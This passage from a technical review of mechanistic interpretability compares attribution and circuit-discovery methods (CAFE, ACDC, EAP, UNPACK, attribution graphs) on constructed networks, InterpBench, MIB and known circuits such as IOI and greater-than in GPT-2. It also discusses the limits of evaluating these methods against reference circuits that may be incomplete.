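Even complete knowledge of a network may not settle what the correct attribution is. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, constructed networks in which one input can cancel another. Each number x_i has a switch c_i, which removes the number's effect when it is 1:

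$$y = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i = 0]\,w_i x_i.$$

A network can compute this exactly with two neurons per pair. Each neuron receives x_i or −x_i, minus a large multiple of the switch c_i, so both neurons are inactive when the switch is on. The team defined the correct attribution to the number x_i as w_i x_i, whether or not the switch is on. The switch should get −w_i x_i when it is on and 0 when it is off.

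For a single pair with w = 2, x = 3 and c = 1, the output is 0, and the correct attributions are 6 for the number and −6 for the switch. Gradient times input gives 0 to both because the neurons are inactive. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 0 to both, because the neurons stay inactive along the whole path. The Shapley value gives 3 and −3, because it averages the contributions when the number comes first (6 and −6) with those when the switch comes first (0 and 0).

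The table shows each method's root-mean-square error relative to the correct attributions. The last column is for ReLU networks trained on examples of the same rule.

| Method | Constructed, 2 pairs | Constructed, 100 pairs | Trained, 2 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.31 | 1.14 | 3.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.31 | 1.14 | 3.18 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.81 | 3.24 | 1.81 |
| LIME | 1.69 | 3.59 | 1.69 |
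| Shapley value sampling | 1.59 | 0.57 | 1.59 |
| CAFE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

CAFE, the team's own method, tracks positive and negative contributions separately through the network. A setting from 0 to 1 determines how much cancelled contributions count, and the table uses 1. LIME and kernel SHAP, which estimate attributions from altered copies of the input, did worst with 100 pairs, perhaps because their default number of samples is too small for so many inputs.

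Shapley value sampling has about half the error of the gradient methods, as in the example, but this doesn't mean it gets half of the mechanism wrong. All three sets of attributions in the example sum to the output of 0, and the Shapley value's axioms would make 3 and −3 the correct answer. The team's definition instead assigns credit as if the number always came before the switch. The results clearly show that gradient methods can hide a conflict, but CAFE's perfect score depends partly on a definition that suits it.

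The second example in the paper involves a bias. A network can compute XNOR, which is 1 when two binary inputs are equal, as

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

For the input (1, 1), both neurons receive 0 and the output is the bias of 1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all assign zero to both inputs and nothing to the bias. So does DeepLIFT RevealCancel, although it was designed to detect some cancellations. Each input's Shapley value is also zero, because the input lowers the output by 1 when added first and raises it by 1 when added second. CAFE assigns 1 to the bias and gives each input both a positive and a negative contribution of 1, which a single score per input cannot represent.

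Dejl and colleagues estimated how common such conflicts are by counting neurons that were inactive despite having nonzero inputs. In networks trained on real tabular data, the average was 49% for MLPs and 30% for transformers. These figures may be too high, because the count includes neurons whose inputs all push them toward inactivity and so do not conflict.

The real data has no known attribution to compare with, so the team tested faithfulness by altering the inputs. The intermediate setting of 0.5 generally did best, rather than the setting of 1 that matched the constructed networks. For transformers, CAFE holds the attention patterns fixed, so its success on MLPs is not evidence about the QK circuit.

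### Rankings on InterpBench and MIB

The correct set of connections in an InterpBench model is known, so a method can be scored by its AUC for separating true connections from false ones. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervention, did best overall. It scored significantly higher than edge attribution patching (EAP) and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components or connections. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from the component version of subnetwork probing about 74% of the time.

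ACDC was not significantly better than EAP with integrated gradients, although 16 models are too few to show that the two are equally good. EAP with integrated gradients was not significantly better than subnetwork probing on connections.

Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, rated ACDC and subnetwork probing about equal, so the ranking depends on where the known answer comes from. The new ranking may also reflect how the team made the models. The team found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models until every intervention on the validation data gave the right result. Small gradients would put plain EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage they might not have in an ordinary model.

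The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, uses larger models. It covers four tasks (IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Nobody knows the full circuits in these models, so MIB measures behavioural faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction k of the connections, the two scores are

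$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR measures how well the circuits perform the task, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits' performance is from the model's, so 0 is best. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at half of the sizes and 1.2 at the other half, its CPR is 1.0, but its CMD is 0.2 because none of the circuits matches the model. Leaving out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, can improve a method's CPR while making its CMD worse.

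Both integrals weight all values of k equally, so circuits with less than 10% of the connections determine only a tenth of each score, even though these are the circuits someone could hope to understand.

Using their benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues found in April 2025 that attribution methods and learned masks located circuits best. On InterpBench, however, learned masks did worse than ACDC. MIB also includes one model trained to implement a known indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for which the paper reports the AUC.

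A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's own neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported substantial improvements on this part from methods that use nonlinear functions to find the variable. Such results need controls because a flexible function, like the probe on a random network in the previous section, may compute a variable that the model does not use.

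### How UNPACK traces queries, keys and values

Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested UNPACK, which they introduced in May 2026, on circuits found by experiment. UNPACK starts with the logit of the predicted word and passes credit back through the network. At an attention head, it has two stages:

1. It divides the head's credit among the positions the head attends to, according to what each one contributed to the output.
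2. It divides each position's share among the earlier components that produced the query, the key and the value, with one third for each of these three branches.

An MLP layer has only one branch because its values are fixed weights. UNPACK divides the credit among the neurons and then among the components that activated them.

Each step through a head is labeled with its branch, so a researcher can see whether one head affects another by changing where the second head attends or what it moves.

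The equal thirds are a convention, like the other rules for dividing a product. Chen and colleagues tested whether other choices affected their results, but their two main tests of components would not reveal a poor split. The first uses scores that they calculate before passing any credit back. The second ranks components within one branch, where a different split would multiply every score by the same number.

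The first test measures how strongly an earlier component affects later ones. When the later component is an attention head, the interaction score is the standard deviation, across positions, of the earlier component's contributions to the head's attention scores. If the earlier component adds 2 to the attention score at every position, the interaction score is zero, as it should be, because the attention weights don't change. The interaction score measures an effect on the QK circuit that many attribution methods leave out.

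The team then removed each component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between a component's interaction score and this drop in performance, compared within each layer, was 0.72–0.86 for removal from attention inputs and 0.86–0.96 for removal from MLP inputs.

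These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy. The team chose only five components per layer and spread them across the range of scores, which makes the ranking easier to get right. Removing a component from an attention layer's input also changes both the keys and the values, while the score measures only the component's effect through the keys.

The second test used the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had identified which heads interact and through which branch. UNPACK ranked the earlier heads that fed each branch on 100 prompts. In the table, rank 1 is the strongest, and "found" is how often the expected type of head appeared anywhere in the list.

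| Known connection | Branch | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous token heads to induction heads | Key | 3 | 98% |

UNPACK also distinguished the branches. S-inhibition heads ranked first for the name movers' queries but only tenth for their keys, where they appeared in 48% of cases. This is good evidence that it can recover these connections, including two that determine where a head attends.

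In the IOI circuit, the second "John" reduces attention to that name, so it should receive less credit for predicting "John" than a name that occurs only once. Chen and colleagues measured this suppression in token scores, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that it cancels the credit a name normally gets for being copied. UNPACK scored 1.09, AttnLRP 0.89 and CP-LRP 0.67. CP-LRP holds attention patterns fixed, so one would expect it to score lowest if the suppression acts through queries. But nobody knows the correct value, so the team does not treat a higher score as better.

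### High credit with or without the task

The rankings in the table leave out layer 0, the first layer of the model. When Chen and colleagues included its heads, the S-inhibition heads fell from first to third, the induction heads from second to fifth, and the previous token heads from third to seventh. Duplicate token heads stayed first, but two of them are in layer 0.

To test whether the layer-0 heads were doing anything specific to the task, the team used matched control prompts in which no name repeats, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". These prompts give the duplicate token and S-inhibition heads nothing to detect or suppress, so credit that comes from the task should disappear.

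For the heads in the known circuit, credit fell on the control prompts. One duplicate token head in layer 3 supplied 4.39% of the credit to the S-inhibition heads on the original prompts and 0.21% on the controls. A layer-0 head outside the circuit supplied 13.86% on the original prompts and 14.40% on the controls. Someone who saw only the original prompts would conclude that the layer-0 head was about three times as important as the duplicate token head.

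On the control prompts, heads in the known connections appeared 30–70 percentage points less often in layers 2–6 and about 15 points less often in layers 7–8. The strongest other heads appeared at most 19 points less often, and layer 0 hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a bias, contributing to every prediction whatever the task.

A constant contribution can still be necessary. In all five Pythia models, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by more than 1,000 when the team removed the token embeddings from the inputs to later MLP layers. The control separates what is specific to the task from what the model needs for almost any text, but it does not show that the credit assigned to layer 0 is wrong.

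### The greater-than mechanism in GPT-2

A second well-studied circuit completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien showed in 2023 that particular MLP neurons in GPT-2 small promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

Chen and colleagues checked four groups of connections in this circuit, scoring each group by the median rank of its best-placed member. These ranks were between 4 and 10 with layer-0 components included, and all were in the top four with them excluded. This measure is generous because it ignores lower-ranked members. Of six heads that reportedly feed one MLP layer, the best ranked 2nd and the worst 31st. The team had no matched control prompt for this task, so they could not check whether the layer-0 credit was independent of the task.

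Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested attribution graphs on the same task. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, with an average of 79 active per token. When the transcoder replaced the MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's 59% of the time. The team built a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely outputs, and measured how strongly each feature promoted every possible year. They repeated this measurement for about 100 starting years.

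The graph broadly matched the earlier work. Many features ran from the last part of "1711" to the end of the prompt, and the most influential ones promoted larger numbers. The team found them without the long series of interventions that the original study needed.

The details differed more. Some of the strongest features hardly depended on the starting year. One mainly promoted years above 60, so it would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90. Other features, which Goodfire compares to special-case lookups, were very narrow, including one that contributed only when the starting year was 11. Another influential feature did the opposite of the task, promoting small numbers when the starting year was below 27.

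The graph also included features without clear counterparts in the earlier circuit. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years and ranked sixth of 146 for the output "20". It was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests it represents opposition in general. Another feature promoted multiples of 5.

Several things could explain these differences. Goodfire selected features from one prompt, while the original study averaged over many, which might remove the narrow features. The team also measured each feature's direct contribution separately, which ignores interactions between features. The lookup-like features may come from the transcoder, since transcoder training can favour lookup tables, as in the Boolean network. Or GPT-2 may have parts that the original study missed. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because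 the original circuit is not a complete account either.

### When the reference circuit is incomplete

This problem affects every score based on a circuit found by experiment. Suppose a model uses four heads for a task, two of which are interchangeable, and researchers looked for the circuit by removing one head at a time. Their circuit contains only the other two heads. A new method that finds all four will seem wrong about half of them, while a method that also tests heads one at a time will seem perfect. A method can therefore agree with the reference because both missed the same heads.

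Wang and colleagues' own tests showed that the IOI circuit was incomplete, and Gupta and colleagues point out that circuits of this kind are not guaranteed to be the ones the model implements. The circuit was found with path patching, which replaces activations with their values on a different prompt, so a component that behaves identically on both prompts has no measured effect. UNPACK measures the total contribution on one prompt, so some of its disagreement with the IOI circuit over layer 0 would have occurred even if both methods worked perfectly.

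Trained circuits avoid part of this problem because researchers choose the circuit in advance. However, the strict training in InterpBench pushes every component outside that circuit to have no effect on the task, so these models cannot be used to test whether a method would find a backup outside the main circuit. Such backups are among the pathways that attribution is most likely to miss.

There is no agreed solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems and proposes a common framework with five dimensions. In the meantime, when an attribution method disagrees with a reference circuit, researchers can test what the method predicts. For example, if GPT-2 uses the feature for even numbers, subtracting that feature's contribution from the original model should make even years less likely after an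 odd starting year.
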